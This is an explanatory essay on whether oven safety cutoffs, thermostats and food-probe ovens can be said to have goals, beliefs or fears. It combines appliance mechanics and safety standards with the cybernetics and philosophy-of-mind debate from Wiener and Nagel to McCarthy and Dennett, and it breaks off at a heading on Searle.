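# Does an Oven's Safety Cutoff Have a Goal or a Fear? Simple Control Devices and the Line to Intelligence

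## What do a safety cutoff, a thermostat and an oven that judges doneness each do?

A thermal cutoff is a safety switch that breaks an appliance's heating circuit at a temperature the appliance should never reach. Ovens, kettles and room heaters commonly contain one, and in an appliance that works properly it may do nothing for years. People often say that the switch "wants" to prevent a fire or is "afraid" of overheating. Others reply that a switch is a fixed mechanism and wants nothing, and they contrast it with an oven that judges when the food is done. Philosophers of mind and writers on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) have long had a similar argument about the thermostat. Much of the disagreement depends on what these devices physically do.

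### From a melting pellet to a food probe

The simplest of them is the one-shot cutoff, also called a thermal fuse. In the type shown in *Upper Limit Temperature Protection*, a data sheet from the manufacturer Therm-O-Disc, a solid pellet holds a pair of spring-loaded contacts closed, and the heater's current runs through them. The pellet melts at a fixed temperature, which lets a compressed spring relax. A second spring then slides the contact away from its lead, and the current stops. Cooling does not reset the cutoff, so someone has to replace it, and Therm-O-Disc requires the repair to include correcting the fault that caused the overheating. The company sells cutoffs rated from 72 °C to 240 °C, and each may open up to 5 °C below its rating but not above it.

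A resettable cutoff has to close again, which calls for a part whose change of shape reverses. The usual choice is a bimetal, and it works like this:

1. The maker bonds two metals face to face, choosing metals that expand at different rates when heated.
2. As the temperature rises, one layer lengthens more than the other. The bond stops the layers from sliding, so the strip bends, with the faster-expanding metal on the outside of the curve.
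3. A plain strip bends gradually and would part its contacts slowly. Many controls therefore use a shallow dished disc, which holds its shape against the growing strain until, at one temperature, it snaps through and pushes the contacts apart.
4. As the disc cools, the strain reverses and the disc snaps back, at a lower temperature than before. Therm-O-Disc calls the gap between the opening and closing temperatures the differential.

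The switching temperature is a property of the metal disc. For the cut-outs described in Talmir's *Thermal Cut-Out Thermostat Manual Reset*, the maker sets it by conditioning the disc at the factory.

Some resettable cutoffs close by themselves once they have cooled, while others stay open until someone presses a button. The bimetal can also be used in a one-shot device. Therm-O-Disc sells a disc that, once open, typically recloses only below about −35 °C, a temperature no working kitchen reaches.

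A thermostat switches heating on and off to keep a temperature near a chosen value, and it may contain the same kind of disc as a safety cutoff. Emerson offers one of its bimetal switches, the 36T, as either a regulating control or a safety limit. Engineers distinguish the two roles by the conditions in which the part works. CENELEC's *EN IEC 60730-2-9:2019/A1:2019* (2019), an amendment to the European standard for household temperature controls, classifies a thermostat as an *operating* control, which cycles between two temperatures during normal use and may be adjustable by the user. It classifies a thermal cut-out (the standard's name for a thermal cutoff) as a *protective* control, which acts only in abnormal operation and has a setting the user cannot change. An electromechanical thermostat need only pass tests of its inherent safety, while a cut-out also needs evidence that its opening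 temperature stays within the maker's declared limits, both from one new sample to the next and after wear.

The food probe is a spike that the cook pushes into a joint of meat. Its tip usually holds a thermistor, a ceramic bead whose electrical resistance falls as it warms. A bimetal switch both senses the temperature and breaks the circuit, but a thermistor only senses, and Therm-O-Disc explains that an electronic circuit has to turn the resistance into a temperature reading. The oven's controller compares that reading with a number the cook has entered, say 63 °C. When the two match, the controller turns the heat off, and it stays off. The closest term in the standard is "temperature limiter", a control that acts in normal use, at one value, and does not switch back during the same job. CENELEC gives the example of a kettle that switches off on boiling.

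An oven that judges doneness uses several signals to estimate how far the food has cooked, and changes or ends the cooking accordingly. None of these signals measures doneness directly.

### A thermostat that sticks closed

Suppose a cook sets an oven to 180 °C. The cutoff's trip temperature given below comes from a real built-in oven, and the other figures that follow are illustrative.

The heater delivers 2,400 watts, the room is at 20 °C, and the oven loses 6 watts for every degree by which it is hotter than the room. Warming the oven by one degree takes 10,800 joules. The temperature T then changes at the rate

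dT/dt = (heater power − 6 × (T − 20)) / 10,800 degrees per second.

At 180 °C the oven loses heat at 960 watts, so the heater has to run 40 per cent of the time. A thermostat that switches the heater off at 185 °C and back on at 175 °C produces this share without calculating it. The oven takes about 75 seconds to climb ten degrees with the heater on, and nearly two minutes to fall back with it off.

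Therm-O-Disc warns buyers that a control can end up permanently closed, through harsh conditions or at the end of its life. If the thermostat's contacts weld together while the oven is at 180 °C, the heater runs without a break. The temperature climbs by 8 °C a minute at first, then more slowly as heat losses grow, passing 248 °C after ten minutes and 297 °C after twenty. If nothing cut the power, the oven would approach 420 °C, where heat losses equal the heater's full power.

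The cutoff does not measure any of those temperatures. In the oven that the *BWOS 30100 Service Manual* covers, the safety thermostat (a cutoff, in the terms used here) responds to the surface of a metal sheet, and it trips when that surface passes 155 °C. The manual gives a failed cooling fan as the fault it guards against, but a heater that never stops warms the same metal. Say that the sheet's temperature exceeds the room's by 45 per cent as much as the cavity's does. In ordinary baking at 180 °C the sheet then sits at 92 °C, far below the trip point. It reaches 155 °C when the cavity is at 320 °C, some 26 minutes after the thermostat stuck. The switch opens and cuts off the heating elements and the electronics together. (A real switch would open somewhat later, because its own temperature lags behind that of its surroundings.)

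What happens next depends on how the cutoff resets. The switch in the manual has a red button, and the oven stays off until someone has dealt with the fault and pressed it. A one-shot pellet rated at 152 °C would have opened slightly earlier and could not be used again. A self-resetting cutoff lets the oven overheat again, because the thermostat is still stuck. If the cutoff recloses when the sheet has cooled to 110 °C, the heater comes back on with the cavity at 220 °C, and the oven swings between 220 °C and 320 °C about every 33 minutes for as long as the power stays connected. CENELEC makes the same distinction, saying that a self-resetting cut-out serves to "regulate" the temperature in fault conditions, while a non-self-resetting one serves to "limit" it. The emergency switch has become a crude thermostat, but not one to rely on. The standard has makers declare between 300 and 10,000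 cycles for such a device, depending on the product, and at this pace 300 cycles would last a week.

### Why the safety switch is simple, and separate

An oven with an electronic controller already has a temperature sensor and a processor, but a separate bimetal cutoff is still useful because the controller can fail. Frigidaire's *Service Data Sheet*, written for technicians who repair its electric wall ovens, has a fault code for "runaway temperature", in which the oven heats although nobody has programmed a cooking cycle. If the heating resumes after the technician disconnects the power for 30 seconds and restores it, the remedy is to replace the controller. A safety rule stored in that controller might fail with it, so the wiring diagram shows a thermal circuit breaker as a separate component.

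In some designs, the safety switch can also cut off the controller. *The Bimetal Switches* describes an electric range in which a bimetal switch under the control console cuts power to the electronic control board if the console reaches 96 °C, without any command from the board.

The switch's simplicity also makes its possible failures easier to test. The current international standard, IEC's *Automatic electrical controls* (2026), includes a class of control that must still open if its sensing element breaks. One way to check this is to break the element by cutting or filing partway through it, then heat the control slowly and see whether the contacts open in time. Another class has a "trip-free" mechanism, so holding down the reset button cannot keep the contacts from opening. It would be far harder to list, let alone test, every way a program reading six sensors might go wrong.

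The switch responds to heat regardless of its cause. It opens the circuit whether the heat comes from a stuck thermostat, a failed fan or a badly chosen mounting place in an oven with no fault. Therm-O-Disc also describes "nuisance trips", in which a pellet that has spent long periods just below its rated temperature shrinks until the circuit opens without any fault. Designers accept some false trips. They can reduce them by choosing a higher temperature rating, but this also delays the cutoff when there is a real fault.

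Safety cutoffs are often simple devices, but they don't have to be. CENELEC allows electronic cut-outs if they meet a stricter class of requirements than electronic thermostats must. An argument based on how simple a pellet or disc is may therefore not apply to every cutoff.

### Five terms

A part's *function* is what someone designed it to do or some process selected it to do. Two identical discs from one production line can have different functions, one regulating an oven and the other protecting it.

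A *set point* is the value someone sets a control device to maintain, such as the 180 °C on the dial. Manufacturers use the term more loosely for any temperature at which a switch operates. In the stricter sense, a one-shot cutoff with a trip temperature of 152 °C has no set point, because it does not maintain that temperature.

In *negative feedback*, a deviation from the set point causes an action that reduces the deviation. The thermostat is the standard example. Too much heat opens its contacts, and the oven then cools until they close again.

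A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something else and can be wrong about it. The temperature reading in an oven's controller is a plausible example. When the runaway-temperature code appears on a cold oven, Frigidaire's technicians first measure the resistance of the sensor circuit, because a defective probe can cause a falsely high reading. It is much less clear whether the curve of a bimetal disc stands for anything in this sense.

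A *fixed rule* links input to output and does not change with the results it produces. The pellet, the thermostat and the food probe's controller all follow fixed rules. The thermostat will switch at 185 °C tomorrow even if today's cake turned out badly. The cook may enter a new target temperature for the food probe, but the results of the last roast do not alter its controller's rule.

### The argument

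The case against the talk of wanting and fearing usually comes in one breath. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Someone designed the switch for a single job, cutting the power at a dangerous temperature.
2. The switch links one input to one output.
3. Nothing in the switch weighs circumstances.
4. Therefore the switch has neither a goal nor a fear.
5. An oven that judges doneness processes information and adapts to what it finds.
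6. Therefore that oven comes nearer to intelligence than the switch does.

The first three steps describe a pellet cutoff accurately, but the inferences drawn from them have problems. Step 4 needs an unstated premise, either that anything with a goal or a fear must weigh circumstances or that it cannot have been given its job by a designer. On several theories of goals, the first requirement is false. Either premise would also mean that an ordinary thermostat has no goal, since it has one input, one output and a designer. Defenders of these premises may not intend that, because many people who deny that a fuse can feel fear still say that a thermostat is "trying" to keep the room at 20 °C. Step 5 depends on the word "adapts", which could mean that the oven responds differently to different food or that it changes how it responds based on past results. Only the second would take it beyond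 a fixed rule.

The conclusions combine questions that can have different answers. Asking whether the cutoff has a *goal* means asking whether it directs its behaviour towards an outcome, and if so, whether that outcome is an open circuit, a cooler oven, or a house that does not burn down. Nothing in the disc detects fire. A *belief* represents things as being a certain way, and it can be wrong. A device might conceivably have something like a goal without any belief about how to reach it.

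*Fear* seems to need more than either, including at least some appraisal of a situation as dangerous to something that matters to the creature. Whether fear must also involve *felt experience*, meaning that there is something it is like to be in that state, is a further question. *Intelligence* has no obvious tie to feeling. Nobody supposes that a chess program able to beat every human player dreads losing, and a rabbit may well be terrified even though it can't play chess. So the oven that judges doneness could be more intelligent than the pellet and still be no closer to being afraid.

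## Does holding a temperature steady amount to having a goal?

The standard argument that a thermostat has a goal comes from a short 1943 paper that never mentions thermostats. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the argument to the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. They and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth then asked what it takes for an animal or machine to act with a purpose. They answered, roughly, that it must correct its own errors as it goes. A thermostat does this, but a one-shot cutoff doesn't, although people usually group the two together.

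### Purpose as the correction of errors

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, studied behaviour from the outside. They considered what goes into an object and what comes out of it, and left its internal construction aside. They then narrowed the field in steps:

1. *Behaviour* is any change in a thing relative to its surroundings.
2. Behaviour is *active* if the thing itself supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone is passive.
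3. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.
4. Purposeful behaviour is *teleological* (directed by its end) if it works by negative feedback, so that the remaining distance from the goal controls what the thing does.
5. Teleological behaviour is *predictive* if the thing allows for where its target is going. A cat runs towards the place where the mouse will be, while an amoeba just follows whatever attracts it.

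"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues that only some machines have a purpose of their own. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement has no final condition to reach. A gun can be used for a purpose, but it can also be fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo has a purpose of its own because reaching the ship is part of how it works.

The paper appealed to readers partly because it also dealt with people. Someone who lifts a glass of water chooses the aim but not the individual muscle movements. In patients with disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. A machine that follows a light behaves in the same way if its feedback overcorrects, since each overshoot produces a larger swing back. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is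 to control this kind of feedback. The comparison is good evidence that human movement relies on feedback, but weaker evidence that feedback is all there is to having a purpose.

The thermostat fits step 4 but not step 5, because it responds to the present temperature without forecasting. Step 2 is harder to apply. A pellet cutoff counts as active because a compressed spring supplies the energy that moves its contact. A bimetal disc is passive because the heat it responds to also supplies the energy that bends it. The thermostat therefore qualifies only if the disc, the heater and the power supply count as a single object. That seems reasonable, but it means that any goal belongs to the whole heating system rather than to the switch alone.

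### Why the one-shot cutoff falls short

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Taylor (1950) disagreed with most of the 1943 paper but clearly restated the idea of negative feedback. He wrote that negative feedback controls an object when the effects of the object's behavior act back on it and oppose that behavior.

A thermostat meets this description. A one-shot cutoff completes only the first half of the loop. Opening the circuit cools both the oven and the cutoff, but cooling can't reset a melted pellet, so the result of the cutoff's action can't change what it does next.

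Overheating makes the cutoff open, and opening reduces the overheating, so in that one movement a deviation does cause its own correction. But the oven then cools through 180 °C, through 100 °C and down to room temperature, and no error along the way, however large, affects the switch. The cutoff also doesn't respond if the temperature keeps rising because fat in the oven has caught fire. A thermostat couldn't put out the fire either, but whether it next switched on or off would still depend on how the temperature changed.

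The 1943 classification also includes purposeful behaviour without feedback, which might suit the cutoff better. Rosenblueth and colleagues put a snake's strike at a frog in this category, because the strike may be too fast for new information about the frog to alter it. (The category is hard to square with their remark that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback.) The cutoff also responds to a definite event, its surroundings reaching 152 °C, so perhaps it belongs with the snake's strike. But a popcorn kernel also bursts when it gets hot enough, and if that is enough to have a purpose, we learn very little by calling the cutoff purposeful.

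A self-resetting cutoff can close the feedback loop on its own. In the oven with the welded thermostat, it kept switching the heater off and on, so it was a feedback device for as long as the fault lasted. A manual-reset cutoff needs a person to close the loop by pressing the button.

### Taylor's objections and the reply

Taylor thought the 1943 definitions were far too broad. If behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, he observed, a motionless object behaves whenever other things move around it, as an oven would each time the cook walked past.

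He also doubted that anyone could say which state is the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly relying on human purposes. The oven's thermostat keeps the disc near a certain temperature, which normally keeps the air in the cavity near 180 °C and so bakes the cake. Any of these could be the goal. If a draught cools the disc, the cavity overheats while the disc stays at the right temperature, which suggests that the system's goal, if it has one, concerns the disc, even though the cook's goal is to bake the cake.

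Taylor also objected that people act purposefully towards goals that are absent or impossible. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, thinks this objection defeats any definition that relies on feedback alone. His example is a salmon swimming back to the stream where it hatched, which is still its goal even though the stream has dried up.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in the same year, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, and said he seemed to object to almost everything they had written. *The Things We Do*, a book about purposeful behaviour, quotes their main example, in which a car follows a man. According to the book, they asked Taylor what difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical controls, rather than a human driver, were steering it. They also complained that Taylor had given no account of purpose. He then gave one that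 relied on belief and desire, which moves the argument to whether a device can have those.

The car is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine can't show purpose simply because it is a machine, but it doesn't help with the salmon. Part of that difficulty comes from the wording of the 1943 paper, which describes feedback in two ways. In one passage, the goal sends out signals that direct the behaviour, as a ship does when a torpedo follows the sound of its engines. In another, the behaviour depends on the difference between the present state and the final one. The second description can still apply when the salmon's stream no longer exists and so can't send signals, because a present state can differ from a final state that is never reached. Thermostats work in this second way. If the cook props the oven door open, the oven may never reach 180 °C, and the heater stays on.

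### Nagel's three tests

In the lectures that he published as "Teleology Revisited" in 1977, the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel tried to state more exactly what a goal-directed system does. He rejected the view that every such system needs an intention, since a tadpole turning into a frog intends nothing. He also rejected the view that it is enough for a built-in programme to control the process. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, reports his counterexample, the knee-jerk reflex, which runs by a programme but doesn't persist towards anything. Nagel held that being goal-directed is a property a system has because of how its parts work together, and he set three conditions:

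- *Plasticity*: the system can reach the goal state by different paths or from different starting points.
- *Persistence*: within limits, the system adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal state.
- *Independence*: no law of nature by itself ties together the variables involved. The system's own organisation has to connect them.

Independence is the hardest of these to grasp. Nagel explained it with the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and reduce the supply of steam. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, quotes Nagel's point that once the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. The two depend on each other only because an engineer has connected them.

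A marble in a bowl shows why Nagel wanted this condition. The "goal state" in its case would be resting at the bottom.

| | Plasticity | Persistence | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble settling in a bowl | Yes. It reaches the bottom from any side. | Yes. It rolls back after a push. | No. Given the bowl's shape, gravity fixes the pull at each position. |
| One-shot cutoff | Barely. It opens whatever caused the heat, but always by the same single movement. | No. It does nothing after opening. | Yes. Only the wiring connects the oven's temperature to the heater's power. |
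| Self-resetting cutoff, with the thermostat stuck | Yes. It brings the sheet back below 155 °C whatever the cause of the heat. | Yes. It opens again each time the sheet overheats. | Yes, for the same reason. |
| Thermostat | Yes. It reaches 180 °C from a cold oven or from a hotter setting. | Yes. It runs the heater for longer if the oven loses more heat. | Yes, for the same reason. |

The thermostat's persistence has a calculable limit. At the example oven's normal heat loss of 6 watts per degree, the heater runs 40 per cent of the time. If a worn door seal raises the loss to 9 watts per degree, the same thermostat keeps the heater on 60 per cent of the time. At 15 watts per degree, the heater never switches off. Above that, the oven can't reach 180 °C.

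The one-shot cutoff and the marble each fail a different test. The marble keeps returning to its resting place, but only because gravity pulls it there. The cutoff depends on an engineered connection but, like the knee-jerk reflex, doesn't keep working toward a result. A manual-reset cutoff also fails the persistence test until someone presses the button, although the switch and the person together might pass it.

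### Is the thermostat only a complicated marble?

Nagel's case for excluding the marble rests entirely on independence, and Bedau argues that no version of the condition works. If it requires at least two independent variables to govern the system, a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the local temperature meets it, though it is still just a pendulum. If it requires two independent forces that restore the goal state, a pendulum with a steel bob meets it when a magnet is placed underneath. The condition also can't require the disturbing and restoring forces to be wholly independent of each other, because a working regulator makes them match.

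Nagel allowed for this last problem by discounting any match that the system itself brings about, as the governor example illustrates. Bedau replies that the same allowance applies to the marble. If the bowl is shattered, the marble's position no longer produces a pull towards the centre, so the marble's return, like the governor's control of the engine, depends partly on an arrangement of parts. A more elaborate arrangement doesn't create a goal either. Bedau imagines a pendulum whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and it has no more of a goal than any other pendulum.

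With its thermostat welded shut, the example oven approaches 420 °C from any starting temperature and returns there after a disturbance. If plasticity and persistence were enough for having a goal, the oven would be seeking 420 °C. Bedau points out that, by that standard, broken systems of this kind would have the wrong goal.

The mathematics makes the resemblance closer still. Take an electronic controller that supplies 960 watts (the oven's normal heat loss) at 180 °C, plus K extra watts for each degree by which the oven is colder than that (and K fewer for each degree above). Within the heater's limits, the temperature changes at the rate

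dT/dt = −((6 + K) / 10,800) × (T − 180) degrees per second.

If K is zero, the heater gives a constant 960 watts and controls nothing. The oven still settles at 180 °C, just as the marble settles at the bottom of the bowl. A positive K makes the oven settle sooner, but the equation has the same form.

The worn door seal reveals a difference between the ovens that is not apparent from the equation. When the heat loss rises to 9 watts per degree, the oven with constant power settles at 127 °C. With K at 20 it settles at 163 °C, and with K at 200 it settles at 178 °C. The controlled oven makes up for most of a change that leaves the uncontrolled one far from 180 °C. This gives Nagel's approach a better defence than Bedau allows, because it tests persistence against changes in the system as well as against pushes. However, this defence makes goal-directedness a matter of degree, because K can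 take any value from zero upwards and there is no sharp point at which an oven stops resembling a marble and begins to pursue a temperature.

Bedau's own explanation is that the marble's behaviour has no value to anything. If an animal had a marble-and-bowl organ that helped it balance, or if people used a marble and bowl to test whether a surface was steady, the marble would become part of a goal-directed system even though it rolled as before. Value may well be part of the answer, but it can't distinguish the thermostat from the one-shot cutoff, because both benefit the cook. It is also unclear whether a benefit to the cook can give the device a goal of its own.

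Okasha is more sceptical, arguing that behaviour alone is too uncertain a guide to which goal, if any, a process has. He suggests that goal-directed processes might share an inner state that represents the goal and helps bring it about. If they don't, goals may be something people project onto whatever looks purposeful to them. A thermostat's dial setting might be such a state, since it helps determine when the contacts open, though it is debatable whether the setting represents anything. A one-shot cutoff has no set point, so it lacks even this candidate.

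### Agency and "wantlike" behaviour

Psychologists still use the thermostat as a model. In *The Evolution of Agency*, Tomasello (2022) asks how creatures that direct their own actions evolved. He argues that organisms can't be prepared in advance for every situation they may meet, so some evolved as feedback control systems that pursue goals and check whether their actions are working. Spinuzzi's (2023) review lists the parts of such a system: a reference value or goal, a sensing device, and a device that compares the goal with what is sensed and makes a decision. Tomasello considers this the only possible model for flexible, intelligent action. Another review, emptywheel's *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution* (2023), explains the model by comparing it to a thermostat.

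An oven thermostat has all of these parts, if a disc that snaps open at 185 °C counts as comparing and deciding. But Tomasello's definition of an agent also includes informed decision-making and self-monitoring, and by feedback he means a psychological mechanism in the brain. He places the first goal-directed agents among early vertebrates. OpenEvo's *Tomasello's Feedback Control Model for understanding the evolution of agency* shows a class of "animate" but "non-agentive" actors before them, so being alive and active isn't enough either. Feedback therefore can't be all that separates agents from other things. Whether a thermostat qualifies also depends largely on when a comparison becomes a decision, which the list of parts doesn't define.

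*The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about the dangers of advanced AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies a looser standard. It calls behaviour "wantlike" if it steers robustly towards a particular outcome. A rock that rolls downhill doesn't qualify, though an object that kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines on its way down would begin to. A house thermostat that keeps the temperature between 70 and 74 °F (about 21 to 23 °C) is among the simplest things that do qualify, even if it contains only a bending strip of metal and no number standing for the temperature.

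This is a modest claim about behaviour. The thermostat's behaviour is only "a little bit like" wanting, because the device doesn't predict consequences, search through possible actions or learn from what happens. If its thermometer sticks at 67 °F, it will run the heater indefinitely. Some animals are hardly more flexible. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to the entrance of her burrow and go inside to inspect it. While she was inside, he moved the cricket a few inches away. The wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and Fabre reported repeating the trick forty times with the same result. In another colony of the same species, a wasp stopped inspecting the burrow after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. If Anyone Builds It treats that change as a step towards more purposeful behaviour, but allows that slightly less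 rigid reflexes might explain it.

The account leaves out what it is like to want something, if it is like anything, and it gives no clear reason to exclude the marble. The rock fails because a ravine can trap it, but a smooth bowl has no ravines. Whether the one-shot cutoff counts as having a goal would depend on which part of the description matters most. The supplement also describes a thermostat as restricting the temperatures a house can have, and a cutoff similarly keeps an oven from reaching 420 °C, though it moves only once and does no steering.

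## When is it right to say that a device believes or wants something?

The word "goal" can describe behaviour without implying much about a mind. "Thinks" and "wants" are harder to use that way, though manufacturers sometimes do. The instructions for one electric blanket warned that a control placed on a radiator would "think" the entire room was hot and let the bed go cold. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1983) admitted that most people can understand such a control without the word, but thought the manufacturer was probably right that it would help some users. It is harder to decide whether the blanket actually thinks, and the same question applies to the oven's cutoff.

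### Three beliefs and one goal

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) called it *legitimate* to ascribe a belief or a want to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He called it *useful* when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, its past or future behaviour, or how to repair or improve it. He added that it is perhaps never logically required, even for humans. He also considered mental qualities separately, so a machine could have a belief without having many other mental qualities.

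McCarthy gives practical reasons for ascribing beliefs to a computer program even when you have its complete listing and could in principle work out everything it will do. Simulating the program might be a billion times too slow, and its state at a given moment is usually hidden from view. Someone looking for a fault may do best by asking which false belief the program has, and then examining only the code that produces it. These reasons all concern the limits of what people can find out, so they are weakest for a machine as easy to understand as a thermostat. McCarthy chose the thermostat as an example because its simplicity makes clear what ascribing beliefs involves.

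He wrote B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. He doubted that any general formula could read beliefs directly off a machine's structure. Instead, one proposes a whole set of beliefs and judges it by several criteria:

- It contains the obvious consequences of its own members and is as consistent as possible.
- It changes for good reasons, for example because of a new observation.
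- If some of the beliefs express goals, the machine mostly does what it believes will achieve them.
- Of two sets that account for the behaviour equally well, the smaller is better. A stone therefore gets no beliefs.

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat off one degree above its setting, turns it on one degree below, and leaves it unchanged in between. He ascribed three beliefs to it, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, such as whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. The thermostat doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold" to have the first belief, because the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language.

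An oven's snap disc may not need all three beliefs. It has two positions, and between 175 °C and 185 °C it stays in whichever one it is already in. "Too hot" and "too cold" are enough to explain its switching, so McCarthy's preference for smaller sets of beliefs would favour just those two.

He conceded that nobody needs to attribute beliefs to thermostats to study them, and said he defended the practice partly as a provocation. The modest benefit he claimed was that the same few beliefs fit all thermostats, even though they measure temperature in different ways. He also denied that complexity was the main issue, since a car is more complex than a thermostat, yet it is hard to say what a car believes.

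His own house provided a better example. It had thermostats upstairs and downstairs, and another that controlled when the furnace heated the water. When it became too hot upstairs, the household considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly "believed" that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat that the water was too cold. They found that a controller had tried to turn off the flow of hot water but the valve was stuck, so neither thermostat had made a mistake.

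No part of the system could detect that its command had failed, so McCarthy saw no reason to say the system knew of the failure. The household adapted by turning off the heating until the whole house had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. McCarthy wrote that the system was physically capable of doing the same but lacked "the knowledge or the will". A more advanced system would know whether its actions had succeeded, report the failures and adapt to them.

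Talking about belief was useful here because it separated a wrong reading from a failed command, which need different repairs. McCarthy would even say that a thermostat whose wires have been cut still knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so may help the person fixing it.

The safety cutoff does worse by McCarthy's standards. If a cook wants to prevent a fire, we can expect her to move a tea towel away from the hob, unplug a smoking toaster and keep the oven door shut on burning fat. A pellet cutoff does none of these things. We therefore don't learn the same information from "it wants to prevent a fire" as we do when the same is said of the cook, so the description fails McCarthy's condition for legitimacy.

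A narrower ascription, such as "it believes the oven is too hot", works until the oven cools. The melted pellet stays open at 20 °C, so we would have to say either that it now believes a cold oven is too hot, or that its belief was always "the oven has been too hot at some time". McCarthy compared finding a machine's beliefs to solving a cipher, where two different solutions almost never fit the same text unless the text is very short. The pellet acts only once, so its behavior is like a very short text, and both ascriptions fit it.

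### What does the stance predict?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made successful prediction the test of belief. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three strategies for predicting what something will do:

- The *physical stance* uses a thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. An engineer who works out when a pellet will melt is taking this stance.
- The *design stance* assumes that a thing will work as its design intends. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. If someone fills the clock with liquid helium, it is time to go back to physics.
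- The *intentional stance* treats a thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe given its situation, then what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes.

People constantly use the intentional stance on one another, with great success. In Dennett's example, a woman learns by telephone that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks for a bottle of wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The eavesdropper's success would look like magic to a Martian who knew physics perfectly but didn't think in terms of beliefs. The Martian could make the same prediction only by calculating a huge number of physical interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away.

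The philosopher Robert Nozick had objected some years earlier that clever enough Martians could predict people without ascribing beliefs to them, just as engineers can understand a thermostat without doing so. If belief depended on what an observer needed, people would be believers to each other but not to the Martians. Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements or vocal sounds, and the market will respond to all of them in much the same way. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective matter.

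On Dennett's view, a true believer is any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. He saw that this definition might count too many things as believers. If we suppose that the lectern in a lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, we can predict that it will stay put, and it does. Dennett excluded the lectern because the stance adds no predictive power. We already knew the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

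Attributing a want to the cutoff is slightly more useful than attributing one to the lectern. Someone who knew only that an oven contained a device that "wants to prevent overheating" could predict that the device would act if the oven got far too hot. But the design stance gives that prediction just as easily, since a safety switch is designed to cut the power when that happens. They would still need the maker's data to know that the switch opens at 152 °C. The description could also lead them to expect several things that are false, for example that a one-shot cutoff would let the oven work again once the danger had passed.

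Dennett might have called this a very poor case of wanting. He allowed that the strategy works, at least a little, even on lightning. An electrician had told him that lightning always wants to find the best path to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best, so one can protect a water pump by making a better path more obvious. Dennett didn't want to list which things really have beliefs and which we only treat as having them, and his test is better for comparing devices than for drawing a line between them.

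### A thermostat that could be minding a water tank

Dennett considered the thermostat close to the simplest intentional system worth discussing. He was willing to grant it perhaps half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or the boiler is on, but thought even this gave it too much credit, because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same control mechanism could regulate the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different inputs and outputs. The most we can say is that it believes some A is too F, where only its current connections make A the room and F cold.

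He then imagined giving the thermostat more connections to the world:

1. It gets more ways to find out about the temperature. An eye lets it see people huddled and shivering, and an ear lets it hear them say how cold they are.
2. It gets some geography. If it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold.
3. It gets more to do. It chooses the boiler's fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping.

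With these additions, an internal state that once only switched a boiler can now follow from several kinds of evidence and serve as a premise for further conclusions. Each addition also makes the device harder to use for another job, since detecting shivering is no use in a water tank and weather stripping is no use in controlling a train. Eventually only one interpretation of the device's states is workable in practice, though others remain possible in principle, and we then say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

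Dennett insisted that there is "no magic moment" at which a device begins to believe or want something. He thought thermostats and people differ only in degree, but so greatly that understanding the inside of a thermostat tells us very little about the inside of a person. In a note, he credited McCarthy with a comparison to ciphers. A longer coded text has fewer possible solutions, and a more complex thermostat can likewise be interpreted in fewer ways.

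The cutoff raises a difficulty for this account. In a pellet or bimetal disc, the part that senses the heat also moves the contacts, so nobody can connect it to a float and use it to monitor a water level. Its tie to temperature is therefore harder to replace than an electronic thermostat's, even though it has far fewer connections to its surroundings. Being hard to put to another use can't be enough for having beliefs about something, because a lump of wax might pass that test, so Dennett must also require a variety of connections to the surroundings.

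The cutoff responds only to the temperature of whatever it touches, so its state, though closely tied to temperature, isn't about an oven or a fire. If the cutoff has a belief at all, it is something like "this is hot".

### Searle's objection and the replies

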